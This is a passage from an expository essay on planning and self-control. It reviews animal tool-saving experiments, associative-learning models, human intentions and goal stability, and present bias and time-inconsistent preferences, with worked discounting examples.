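Experiments with tools avoid this objection for animals that don't store tools in the wild. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus and let the ape choose among several objects, one in four of which would work. The ape went to a waiting room while the experimenters cleared away the objects it left behind. When the ape returned an hour later, it could get the reward only if it had taken a working tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

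The apes did this more often than chance would predict, though far from every time. They also succeeded after an overnight delay of 14 hours. To check whether the apes had merely learned that carrying a tool brought a reward, Mulcahy and Call rewarded new apes for returning with the tool, even though they didn't need to use it. These apes brought a working tool in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the first apes had been planning.

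*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports a similar experiment with ravens. The ravens learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. Later they chose between the useful object and three useless ones, and could use their choice only after 15 minutes. They chose the useful object much more often than the 25% expected by chance. They did so again when the delay was 17 hours, and when the options included a small piece of food they could eat at once. With no delay, their choices were nearly perfect.

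Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf objected in *Flexible planning in ravens?* (2017) that the ravens had already learned which objects brought food, so they could have chosen the stone or cap out of learned preference, without thinking about the future. Osvath and Kabadayi replied that the ravens met a reasonable definition of flexible planning, which is making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in an area where it has no inherited tendency to act that way.

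### How much simple learning can explain

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this objection by simulating both experiments. His simulated animals can't imagine the future. They learn only by association, that is, by linking things and actions with what comes after them. Each animal stores two kinds of value: v, the value of doing a particular action with a particular object, and w, the value that an object or situation has acquired by leading to something good. After each step, both change as follows:

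Change in v = α × (u + w of what comes next − v)

Change in w = α × (u + w of what comes next − w)

Here α is the speed of learning and u is the inborn value of whatever comes next, such as food. Things that lead to food become rewarding in themselves. In Lind's example, a rabbit that has often heard a click before being fed will learn new behaviours that produce only the click.

To apply these equations to the ravens' stone, Lind sets α at 0.2, the value of the good food at 6, the value of the small piece at 2, and the starting value of every action at 1. We leave out a small amount he subtracts for each action. The first time the raven uses the stone and gets food, the sight of the box gains a value of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. On the next trial, picking up the stone leads to the sight of the box, which now has value, so picking up the stone starts to gain value too. After 8 trials, picking up the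 stone is worth about 3.1, and after 35 trials, picking up an object used in the same way is worth almost 6. Kabadayi and Osvath gave the ravens at least 8 practice trials with the stone and 35 with the cap.

In Lind's model, each point of difference in value between two options multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-valued one by about 2.7. The small piece of food is worth at most 2, so a simulated raven would prefer the stone to it by about 3 to 1, and the cap by more than 50 to 1. The raven would simply be choosing the object with the higher stored value, though it would appear to be resisting temptation for a later reward.

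The simulations reproduced many of the real results. Ravens also did better than apes in the model, partly because they had more practice and had learned beforehand that the other objects were useless. When Lind removed w from the model, the animals no longer learned to take the tool, because picking up a stone brings no immediate food. But the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than real ravens did, and the model predicted more success than Mulcahy and Call found when their apes didn't have to use the tool. Lind suggests that the long gap between taking the tool and getting the reward may have prevented those apes from learning.

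Lind's argument seems a convincing criticism of the experiments. The experimenters rewarded correct choices throughout, so the animals could keep learning during the test. Adams and Dickinson prevented this by testing their rats without food. Lind's model also meets Osvath and Kabadayi's definition of planning, although it can't compare imagined futures. The definition must therefore be too weak to show that ravens compare imagined futures.

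But Lind's results don't show that apes and ravens learn only in this way. He concludes only that association can't be ruled out. His equations also fail to predict what rats do in the devaluation test. Making the pellets disgusting in another cage would leave the stored value of pressing unchanged, so a rat that followed the equations would return to the lever and press as before. Real rats press less, so they must know something about which food the lever produces. It would be odd to assume that ravens lack this knowledge. Researchers could test this by spoiling the ravens' food after training and seeing whether they still save the stone.

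### Crows that choose a tool for a particular task

Boeckle and colleagues designed a harder test in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020). Suddendorf and Taylor, who had criticized the raven study, were co-authors. The crows first learned to use different tools with different apparatuses. In the test, a crow saw one apparatus with food in it. Five minutes later, in a different place, it could choose one of five objects, and ten minutes after that it could use the apparatus. The objects included a less attractive piece of food and tools that had been useful for other tasks. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen.

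A general preference for rewarded objects can't explain this, because the right choice changed with the apparatus. Lind's model as published couldn't either, because it has no memory of an apparatus seen five minutes earlier. A more elaborate version might store a rule such as "after this apparatus, take that tool", but it would still need to explain how the crow remembered which apparatus it had seen, and animals' memory for arbitrary sights is usually short.

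This is the best evidence of planning among the tool experiments, but it is limited. New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, so they may be specialists in tools as jays are in storing food. The crows in the experiment also wanted food both when they chose the tool and when they used it, so the experiment tests whether crows can prepare for a particular event, not for a need they don't yet have.

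### Self-control in 36 species

The experiments described so far each involve one or a few species, which makes it hard to say what planning depends on. In *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues gave the same two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species, mostly mammals and birds.

In one task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube through its open ends. The experimenters then replaced the tube with a transparent one, and the animal had to go round to the end again instead of reaching straight for the visible food. In the other task, the experimenters repeatedly hid food in the same container, then moved the food to a different one while the animal watched. The animal had to search the new container instead of the old one.

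Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species that ate a wider variety of foods also did better, but species that lived in larger groups did not. The group-size result contradicted a popular theory that primates evolved self-control mainly to deal with complicated social lives.

The relationship has important exceptions. In 2016, Kabadayi and colleagues found that ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did about as well on the tube task as great apes, whose brains are many times larger. Birds pack neurons more densely than mammals do, so brain size may be a poor way to compare what the two groups' brains can compute. According to the 2020 review *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, even newly hatched chicks with no earlier experience can solve a related problem,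 getting round a barrier by first moving away from the thing they want.

Both tasks measure whether an animal can stop itself from making an obvious but wrong movement. They do not require it to wait for a better reward, prepare for a future need or continue with a difficult task. An animal that has seen glass or clear plastic before may also do better with the tube for reasons unrelated to self-control. The results therefore should not be used to rank species by how well they pursue goals.

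Some kinds of self-control don't seem to need a large brain. Lind points out that shore crabs, bluegill sunfish and great tits ignore poor prey when better prey is common. If we define self-control as giving up an immediate reward for a later one, these animals have it. They may have learned it by association, or inherited it because it helped their ancestors eat well.

### General intelligence or ecological need

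Acting for an outcome does not require much intelligence. Rats do it after moderate training, and the review that describes the thirsty rats reports similar abilities in primates and some birds. More intelligent animals also do not always do it more. With no change in its intelligence, the same rat can press a lever for an outcome on one schedule of rewards and out of habit on another.

The evidence favours the view that what an animal plans for depends on its ecological needs. Scrub-jays rely on stored food to survive in the wild and New Caledonian crows rely on tools, and each species shows foresight about what it relies on. Differences among the great apes are also hard to explain by general intelligence. Bourjade and colleagues reported in 2014 that bonobos and orangutans saved tokens to exchange later but chimpanzees did not, although an earlier experiment had found that chimpanzees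 could save tools.

The ravens are the best evidence for a more general ability, since wild ravens don't depend on tools and have no use for bottle caps. If they were planning, they must have applied an ability that evolved for something else, perhaps for hiding food from other ravens. But if Lind is right that learning by association is enough to explain their behavior, the ravens show only that clever animals can learn long sequences of actions, and the case for general planning is much weaker.

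The two explanations also overlap. A varied diet may favour larger brains, and a larger brain may make it easier to exploit a varied diet. MacLean's comparison can show that diet, brain size and performance are correlated, but not which came first. Experimenters could learn more by testing related species with similar brains but different ways of life, or by giving jays and crows problems unrelated to food storage or tools.

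Even on the most favourable reading, the animals in these experiments had modest goals. The longest delays were 14 hours for apes and 17 hours for ravens, and the goal was food. Planning well in one area also doesn't make an animal consistent in general, since jays can make contradictory choices between foods, as bees and ants can between other options. Intelligence may help an animal find a longer route to something it wants, but none of these experiments shows that it gives the animal larger goals.

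## How people form and keep long-range plans

The longest delay in the animal experiments was 17 hours. A person who decides at sixteen to become a surgeon may wait fifteen years before she operates on her own, and then do the job for another fifteen. She has much the same short-term drives as other people, for food, rest, company and status. None of these is a drive to do surgery, and on most evenings several of them will interfere with her plan.

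### From a wish to a plan

Suppose a woman imagines becoming a surgeon after one repairs her brother's injured hand. The idea attracts her because it appeals to drives she already has, such as curiosity and the desire for respect. She would also like to be a professional violinist, and for a while she can want both.

Then she works backward. She needs a medical degree to train as a surgeon, a place at medical school to get the degree, and good marks in chemistry to get the place, so she should finish this week's problems. Only the nearest step has to be detailed. The subgoals also give her rewards along the way, which helps because people tend to give distant rewards little weight. When working as a surgeon at thirty-one seems too far off to motivate her, the prospect of a good mark next Friday can still get her to study.

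At some point she stops comparing careers and settles on medicine. She now has an intention as well as a desire. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two by saying that a person may have conflicting desires but not conflicting intentions. Her intention also rules out some later options. When an orchestra offers her a year's tour starting the month her course begins, she declines without working out how much she would enjoy it. She can still consider a Saturday concert on its merits, because it doesn't conflict with anything.

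She also revises the plan. At twenty-five she learns that the training takes two years longer than she thought, and she carries on. If she developed a tremor in her hands, she would have to give up her plan to operate, but she could still pursue the larger goal of treating patients by becoming a radiologist. A plan can therefore last thirty years even if most of its steps hadn't been worked out at the start and some of the original ones were later dropped.

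### Why a limited mind needs intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do as each moment arrives. One of his answers is that thinking takes time and effort. If the student had ten courses of action open to her each year, there would be 10^30 possible ways to spend thirty years, too many to compare even once. His other answer is that people need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Her parents can't save for her fees, and she can't sensibly choose her school subjects, unless she can count on still wanting to study medicine later.

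In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), Bratman, Israel and Pollack had already turned this account into a design for an artificial agent. They point out that the world keeps changing while an agent thinks, so a long calculation may be out of date by the time it ends. In their design, an existing plan reduces the amount of thinking by giving the agent a specific problem to solve, such as how to get to a meeting on time, and by screening out options that conflict with the plan.

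A plan can be useful while still incomplete. Bratman and his co-authors give the example of someone who plans to buy a book and to spend all her cash at lunch. The two plans conflict if she has decided to pay for the book in cash, but not if she has left the method of payment open, since she could use a card. Leaving details open avoids some conflicts and saves the effort of working out details that may have to change. But she has to settle them in time, or the plan will fail.

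An intention is only useful if it is fairly stable. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what the person now believes, which she has no reason to stick to if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this leaves out the time and effort that reconsidering takes. In his example, someone has decided to go to the theatre and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. Suppose she would enjoy the quartet more than the play, but finding this out and rearranging her evening would take more effort than the extra enjoyment is worth. She is then better off not reconsidering, even though she would change her mind if she did.

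A person can't know whether a plan is worth reconsidering without doing some of the thinking she is trying to avoid. So, Bratman says, people mostly rely on habits that determine when they reconsider, and following such a habit is reasonable if it serves the person well enough in the long run. This defence risks what the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called rule-worship, which is following a rule even when you can see that breaking it would be better. Bratman tries to avoid this by restricting the defence to cases in which the person does not stop to deliberate.

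The habits can lead an agent to reconsider its plans too often or too rarely. In the 1988 design, a separate mechanism can override the screening when something important enough comes up. If this mechanism is too sensitive, the agent reopens its plans at every surprise, so having plans saves it no effort. If the mechanism isn't sensitive enough, the agent continues with a plan that no longer makes sense.

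This makes coherence harder to measure. Someone who keeps to her plan in the theatre case takes an option she would rank lower if she reconsidered. That could lower her score on a test of consistent choice but would raise it on a test of constancy over time.

### Keeping a goal that has become the worse one

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people form such commitments without being asked to. Fifty students moved a figure around a grid to reach either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible, with a bonus for efficiency. The instructions didn't mention intentions, but did warn that random drifts would sometimes push the figure off course. In the last round, as soon as a student made a move that favoured one restaurant, the program deliberately pushed the figure so that it ended up closer to the other.

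Thirty-five of the 50 students still went to the restaurant they had first headed for. A simulated agent that maximizes expected utility at each step switched in all 50 of its runs. When random drifts in earlier rounds left the two restaurants equally far away, people kept their original target in 30 of 41 cases, while the simulated agent did so about half the time. People also kept their target more often when they had taken longer to reveal it.

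The researchers take this as evidence that intention is a separate mental state from desire. A simpler explanation is possible, because the simulated agent can recalculate without penalty. With a small penalty for each recalculation, it might also have continued to the first restaurant, since the detour was only a couple of steps. The experiment shows that people stick with a goal after an agent that recalculates without penalty would drop it, as Bratman's account predicts, but not that they would stick with a career that had become much worse than the alternatives.

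### How many steps ahead people plan

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) measured how people search through future moves. In the experiment, 46 volunteers saw six boxes on a screen and used two keys to move between them. Each move won or lost a known amount. The task was to earn as much as possible in a set number of moves, from two to eight, so there were up to 256 possible sequences to consider.

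The volunteers often stopped considering a sequence once it reached a large loss. If a move that loses 70 leads to one that wins 140, the pair gains 70, but someone who stops at the loss sees only −70 and looks elsewhere. For one group, the large loss was 140, and stopping there didn't lower the best total they could reach, because there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss. For the other groups, the large loss was 100 or 70, so avoiding it often meant giving up a larger gain. People in these groups were just as likely to stop. In the best-fitting model, 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to cut off their search after a large loss than after other moves.

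The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but their tendency to stop remained when the researchers allowed for that. Past rewards also misled them. One box was worth entering because a large reward lay beyond it. When people had only one move left, they couldn't reach that reward, but on about 40% of those trials they still entered the box and lost 20 when they could have gained 20.

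Even so, a model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77% of people's choices, so they were clearly planning. The best model, which included early stopping and the influence of past rewards, predicted 91%.

Practice can make people plan further ahead. Much of the evidence comes from a version of four-in-a-row played on a four-by-nine board, which has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search model to people's moves and reported in 2023 that players searched deeper as they became more expert. A version of that model in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, set to match people who had played for hours, searches about five moves ahead. These depths are estimates, since nobody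 can observe the search directly. But if a few hours of playing a game can change how far ahead a person plans in it, planning depth depends on familiarity as well as intelligence.

Five to eight moves can take the student far into a career, because each one is much larger than a move in a board game. "Get into medical school, qualify, train in surgery" is only three steps long and covers about fifteen years. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that people committed to a distant destination before they had reached the nearer one. They note that someone may have no plans for next week but have decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics and then visit the Louvre.

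Planning in large steps may also help people think past losses. Medicine begins with fees, exams and lost sleep, and someone who stopped planning at that point would never consider the career that follows. Huys's volunteers could accept a large early loss in a three-move problem, but tended to avoid the same loss when it came later in a five-move problem. Treating ten hard years as one step may make it easier to consider what comes after them.

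### How often intentions become action

People's intentions predict their behaviour well. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, so differences in intention account for 28% of the variation in behaviour. But a correlation can exaggerate the influence of intentions. Someone who already runs three times a week will intend to run next week and will probably do it, even if forming the intention has no effect.

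*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) avoided this problem by combining 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. Compared with the untreated group, the treated group's average was 0.66 standard deviations higher for intentions and 0.36 higher for behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64% of them. Both figures would be 50% if the treatments had no effect.

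Even this may overstate the effect of intentions, because a treatment that strengthens an intention could also change behaviour in other ways, such as by teaching a useful skill. McDermott notes that a later meta-analysis on physical activity, by Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau in 2012, found a weaker effect on behaviour than Webb and Sheeran had. Prestwich (2015) concludes from the experiments that people have less intentional control over their behaviour than the correlations had suggested.

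Deciding in advance when to act helps people carry out their plans. An implementation intention, or if-then plan, specifies a situation and a response to it, such as "If I have finished dinner, then I will open my chemistry book." Cheng and colleagues describe an experiment in which people listed projects in early December that they wanted to finish over Christmas. Those told to make more detailed plans completed more of their projects.

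*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found an average benefit of d = 0.65. With 642 tests now available, estimates range from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome, so the original figure is near the top. The plans work better when people are strongly motivated, rehearse them and phrase them as "if" and "then".

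Like a habit, an if-then plan makes a situation trigger a response, but a person sets it up deliberately and without long repetition. Someone who plans to study in the evening also doesn't have to decide again each night whether to do it. These plans work without making people more intelligent, and they need not make people want the goal more. Their success therefore suggests that many people who fail to act on an intention do want what they say they want but lack a reliable way to get started.

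### Whether life goals last for decades

Psychologists have also followed people for years to see whether their major goals change. Roberts, O'Donnell and Robins (2004), in *Goal and Personality Trait Development in Emerging Adulthood*, asked 298 students to rate the importance of their life goals six times over four years at college. Atherton (2021), in *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals*, followed 251 people from age 18 to 40. The goals were broad (aesthetic, economic, family, hedonistic, political, religious and social), and some are close to what people usually call values.

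Both studies found that goals were fairly stable in rank order, and that on average people rated them as less important over time. Rank-order stability measures whether people keep their positions relative to each other. If three students rate the importance of wealth at 9, 7 and 5, and twenty years later at 6, 4 and 2, their rank order is perfectly stable although all of them care much less about money. Rank-order stability is therefore weak evidence about whether any one person has kept the same priorities.

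Profile stability is a better measure for that purpose. It compares the pattern of a person's own ratings at different times. Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements* reports on a study that used both measures on two samples of young Icelanders (485 and 1,339 people) over 12 years. Both kinds of stability were relatively high, though most goals again became less important as people entered adulthood.

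These results are evidence only that people's broad priorities stay constant over time. A surgeon who becomes a banker might give exactly the same ratings as before. The ratings also don't show what people did about their goals, and a goal's rating may fall because the person has achieved it.

Goals that are as stable as personality traits can still change a good deal. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) analysed data on 166,971 people from four countries. Average levels of the main personality traits changed over the lifespan about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. In a separate survey of 887 Americans, respondents expected traits to change less than almost anything else about a person.

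### Salamon's argument that people are not automatically strategic

People can keep a goal for decades and still pursue it badly. *Humans are not automatically strategic* (Salamon, 2010), an influential LessWrong post, begins with another user's example of a man whose only ambition is to be the best comedian ever, and who decides to improve by watching reruns of the cartoon *Garfield and Friends*. Salamon thinks most people pursue their goals roughly this way. Some train for years "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries. Others type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor, or spend every Saturday on leisure without noticing which activities they enjoy.

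She thinks such people fail for the same reason an eight-year-old fails a calculus test, not because they secretly fear success. Most possible answers are wrong, and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Most things a person could do about a goal are likewise ineffective. To find the effective ones, people have to ask what exactly they are trying to achieve and how they could tell whether they were getting closer, find out how others have done it, test several methods, and put most of their effort into the best. They can do all this, but they don't do it automatically. Instead, they remember the goal and choose something that feels associated with it. *Humans are not automatically strategic inner work edition*, a follow-up from 2026, gives the example of someone who wants to learn Chinese and downloads Duolingo.

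The experiments on intentions support part of Salamon's account. She says that verbal reasoning is better at abstract thought than the motivational systems that control most behaviour. She knows that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and that exercise would help her, but knowing this doesn't automatically change what she feels like doing. If she is right, we would expect a gap between intention and behaviour. If-then plans also fit her view, since they help people who evidently had not made such plans on their own.

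Bratman's theory suggests a partial defence of the people she criticizes. Looking for better methods takes effort, and someone who kept re-examining every goal and method would get little done. This might excuse the man who doesn't keep records of his Saturdays, but not the trainee who never compares salaries, because a few hours of research is very little time compared with years in the wrong profession.

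Huys's volunteers look far more strategic than the comedian, but they had an easier problem. They could see every box on the screen and knew what each move would pay. The comedian has to work out what his options are, which planning experiments rarely test. The medical student is somewhere in between, because schools and hospitals have already set most of the steps she must take. Her thirty-year career is therefore weaker evidence of strategic thinking than it first appears.

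Salamon's deeper explanation is that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence". She guesses that perhaps 5% of people could understand why her list of methods is useful once someone pointed it out, but gives no data. Her own examples suggest a different explanation. She already understands that the glass floor is safe, so more intelligence would not obviously make her less afraid of it. She recommends practice, such as walking across the floor often enough that her brain learns she can't fall through.

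## Preferences that reverse with time, and self-control

People sometimes abandon a plan when the time comes to carry it out. On Monday, a medical student may prefer studying on Friday evening to going to a party. On Friday she wants to go to the party, and on Saturday she wishes she had studied. Her preferences are inconsistent over time, because they changed without her learning anything new about parties or exams. The usual explanation is the way people discount the future, meaning how much less they value a reward when they have to wait for it.

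### Three ways to discount the future

Suppose a reward of size A arrives after D days, and V is its value to the person now. Researchers mostly use three formulas:

- exponential: V = A × δ^D
- hyperbolic: V = A / (1 + kD)
- quasi-hyperbolic: V = A if the reward is immediate, and V = β × δ^D × A if it is not

Here δ is a number slightly below 1, and a larger k means steeper discounting. If the extra factor β is below 1, it reduces the value of everything that isn't immediate, so the person has present bias. A lower β means a stronger bias.

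Take a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 who can have either 50 on some date or 100 fifteen days after that date.

| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 100 |
| 10 | 25 | 28.6 | 100 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | tie |
| 0 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

A month ahead, she plans to wait for the 100. Five days before the smaller reward is due, she becomes indifferent between the two, and after that she wants the 50.

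An exponential discounter can be just as impatient without ever switching. With δ at about 0.94, 100 in fifteen days is also worth 40, so he takes the 50 today. If both rewards move thirty days into the future, their values fall to 16% of what they were, to 8 for the smaller reward and 6.4 for the larger, and he still prefers the 50. Each extra day multiplies a value by the same δ, so postponing both rewards equally can't change which one is worth more. Only the exponential formula has this property for every pair of rewards. Anyone who discounts in another way, and applies the same formula afresh each day, will reverse some of their choices.

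In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, preferences reverse only when one of the options becomes immediate. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February nearly everyone would choose the seven hours. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 1, so that any future hour counts as 0.8 of a present one. In February the two options feel like 5.6 and 6.4 hours, so the person prefers the earlier date. On 1 April the seven hours count in full and the eight still feel like 6.4, so the person puts the work off.

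Under exponential discounting, even slight impatience over short periods implies extreme impatience over long ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, imagine a man who cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. If he were an exponential discounter, he would care roughly 40 times as much about today as about a day one year away, which nobody does. They also note that psychologists first proposed the hyperbolic curve in the 1960s to describe how animals respond to delays, so present bias is not unique to people.

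### People who foresee their reversals

O'Donoghue and Rabin call people with present bias "sophisticates" if they correctly predict their later choices, and "naifs" if they expect to stick to their current preferences.

In one of their examples, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. A person without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. A naif with β = 0.5 compares losing 3 now with losing half of 5 next week, and waits. The next week he compares 5 with half of 8 and waits again. He ends up writing the report on the last Saturday and missing the best film. A sophisticate foresees that if she waits on the second Saturday, she will also wait on the third. On the second Saturday she therefore compares losing 5 now with losing half of 13 later, and writes the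 report that day.

Foresight doesn't always help. Suppose the same people have a free ticket for only one of the four films. The naif gives in on the third Saturday and sees the second-best film. The sophisticate knows she would give in then too, so she sees no point in waiting on the second Saturday, and therefore none in waiting on the first. She uses her ticket on the worst film. She reasons correctly but does worse than the naif, so being able to predict one's own reversals doesn't guarantee more consistent behavior.

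She would do better if she could bind herself to a later film, which takes less insight than one might expect. In 1974 the psychologist George Ainslie let pigeons peck a key for a little food at once or wait for more. Most pecked nearly every time. Ainslie then added a second key that, if pecked early enough, kept the first from becoming available. Three of ten pigeons pecked it consistently, and they stopped when it no longer had that effect. They had presumably learned from experience that pecking the second key got them more food, without any theory of their own weakness.

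### How strong present bias is

The best summary of the measurements, *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019), covers 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that all used the same method. Participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, at various interest rates for waiting, and researchers estimate β from how the split changes when the earlier date is today.

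About 77% of the estimates were below 1, and the average was about 0.95. The type of reward made a large difference. The average was between 0.98 and 0.99 for money, but between 0.88 and 0.91 for unpleasant work, so a task counts roughly 10 to 14% more heavily when it has to be done now.

Some of this may be due to selective reporting. Imprecise studies should miss the true value about equally often in both directions, but here they tended to find more present bias, so researchers may have left some of the opposite results unpublished. Imai and colleagues conclude that the corrected values are still close to 1 for money and 0.90 to 0.93 for work. But one of their three correction methods gives 0.99 for work, and the work estimates come from only nine studies. The average bias is probably real but modest, and weaker than everyday complaints about procrastination would suggest.

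Money is also a poor test of how people discount the future. As O'Donoghue and Rabin explain, discounting applies to the time when people enjoy or suffer something, and someone who receives $20 today may not spend it for weeks. If she has savings or can borrow, she should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, however impatient she is. Tedious typing is a better test because it is unpleasant while people do it and can't be saved for later.

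Even a modest bias can be harmful if a person doesn't foresee it. Suppose a task becomes 5% more burdensome with every week of delay, the deadline is in twenty weeks, and β is 0.9. If the burden of doing the task now is 1, the burden of doing it next week seems to be only 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945. A naif waits, faces the same comparison every week, and does the task at the deadline, when it is 2.65 times as burdensome. A sophisticate with the same bias foresees the repeated delays and waits only two weeks.

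### Following the same people over time

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 people choose over seven weeks how many transcription tasks to do at various wages, either that day or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and the estimated β was 0.83. At that value, a person in the April example would put the work off. Participants also predicted their later choices, and showed little awareness that they would want to do less when the time came.

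Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found more awareness of present bias in a three-day online experiment. People chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, and predicted a difference of 10%. The estimates of β for work were between 0.70 and 0.79, while people's predictions implied that they believed it was between 0.80 and 0.88. Most people therefore seem partly sophisticated, in that they expect to choose less work when the day comes but underestimate how much less.

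The same participants showed no present bias for money on average. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, had also found much more inconsistency over effort than over money. The economist Yoram Halevy objected that their participants made the early decisions about effort in a laboratory and the later ones online, so the change of setting might explain the result. Cerrone and colleagues ran everything online and still found the difference, which helps answer his objection. Their test of money has a weakness, though, because the "immediate" payments arrived that evening. According to Imai and colleagues, another experiment found that a delay of a few hours is enough to reduce present bias substantially.

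### Impatience, changed circumstances and inconsistency

Many experimenters ask people, on a single day, about a choice between now and next week and about a similar choice a month away. If someone is patient only about the distant choice, they infer that she will reverse it when it gets close, without waiting to see whether she does. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this inference assumes she will make the same choices in a month as she would in the same situation today, an assumption that may be false.

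He asked economics students in Vancouver how much money they would need to wait an extra week for $100. They answered about waiting from today, and about waiting from a date four weeks later. When the four weeks had passed, he asked them again about waiting from that day. Comparing the second answer with the third shows whether a student kept to her plan. These were the results for 117 students:

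| Pattern of the three answers | Students | Kept to the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 41 | Yes |
| Only the first differed | 15 | Yes |
| Only the third differed | 25 | No |
| Only the second differed | 12 | No |
| All different | 24 | No |

An experimenter with only the first two answers would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students. The experimenter would have called the 15 in the second row inconsistent, though they did what they had planned, and would have missed that the 25 in the third row did not. Only three students exactly fitted the textbook case of present bias, in which someone is equally impatient about the present on both dates and more patient when looking ahead.

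Students could depart from their plans for ordinary reasons. Someone who says in September that she would wait an extra week for $104 may reasonably take the $100 at once if her bicycle is stolen in October. Halevy found some evidence of this. Twenty-five students chose immediate payment at every rate offered at least once. Only four of them gave the same answers on both dates, as one would expect if they were short of cash on one date but not the other. Of the 61 students who departed from their plans, 37 became less patient and 24 became more patient, a split that could be due to chance.

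These results make it harder to treat every abandoned plan as a conflict between goals. The student with the stolen bicycle fails a test of constancy, but her goals may not have changed. The results don't rule out present bias, since Halevy used money. Changed circumstances also explain the work experiments less well, because random changes should make people want to do more work about as often as less, and on average they wanted to do less.

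### Models of a divided self

The discounting formulas describe when preferences reverse. Several theorists have tried to explain what goes on inside a person who wants one thing in advance and another at the time, and their models lead to different predictions.

In 1956 the economist Robert Strotz modeled a person as a series of selves, one for each date, who disagree about timing. Today's self can't command later selves, so she can only restrict their options or choose the best plan that they will actually follow. If Strotz is right, a person will pay to remove an option only when she expects that she would otherwise choose it. A dieter who is certain he will leave cake alone, for example, has no reason to keep it out of the house.

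Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed in 1981 that the conflict takes place within a single moment. In their model, a far-sighted planner shares the mind with a succession of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can restrain a doer by willpower, which is unpleasant, or by rules such as never borrowing to pay for a holiday. Even a dieter who is sure to resist a cake may therefore pay to have it taken away, to avoid having to use willpower. Cerrone and colleagues cite an experiment by Séverine Toussaert in which some people restricted their options although they expected to resist temptation, which Strotz's model can't explain. Thaler and Shefrin also predict that people will save more of a yearly bonus than of the same sum spread over their monthly pay, because a rule is easier to apply to a lump sum.

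In essays from the late 1970s and 1980s, Thomas Schelling described two selves within a person who take turns in command and try to outwit each other. One throws away the cigarettes, and the other goes out at midnight to buy more. Craving, pain or drowsiness can cause the switch, so a preference may reverse and reverse back without any reward getting closer, which discounting alone does not predict. Schelling also doubted that we should always side with the earlier self. A pregnant woman may ask her doctor to refuse her an anaesthetic during the birth even if she begs for it, and it isn't obvious which request the doctor should honour.

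Ainslie's model explains how a person can resist temptation with no planner in charge and no outside help. Successive selves bargain with each other, and each treats the current choice as a precedent. Suppose that every thirty days a person can choose between 50 at once and 100 after fifteen days, and that k is again 0.1. If she considers only today's choice, she takes the 50, because the delayed 100 is worth 40 to her now. But if she believes that she will make the next three choices the same way, she compares four smaller rewards, worth about 75 to her today, with four larger ones, worth about 79, and she waits. Grouping the choices this way would not change an exponential discounter's decision.

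Ainslie's model, unlike the others, predicts that merely seeing a choice as one of a series will make people more patient. Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello found this effect in students in 2001, and Ainslie and John Monterosso found it in 2003 in rats that chose three rewards at a time. The model also explains why a single lapse can do so much damage. A man who has not smoked for a year and then has one cigarette loses his reason to believe that if he refuses a cigarette today, he will keep refusing them. For the same reason, he will be tempted to find an excuse, such as a wedding, to treat today as an exception.

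Observers can't easily tell which model fits by watching people restrict themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin discuss shoppers who keep buying snacks in small packets even though large ones are cheaper. These shoppers may be sophisticates who don't trust themselves with a large packet at home. But a naif who predicts every week that he won't want many snacks would buy the same small packets.

### Willpower and avoiding temptation

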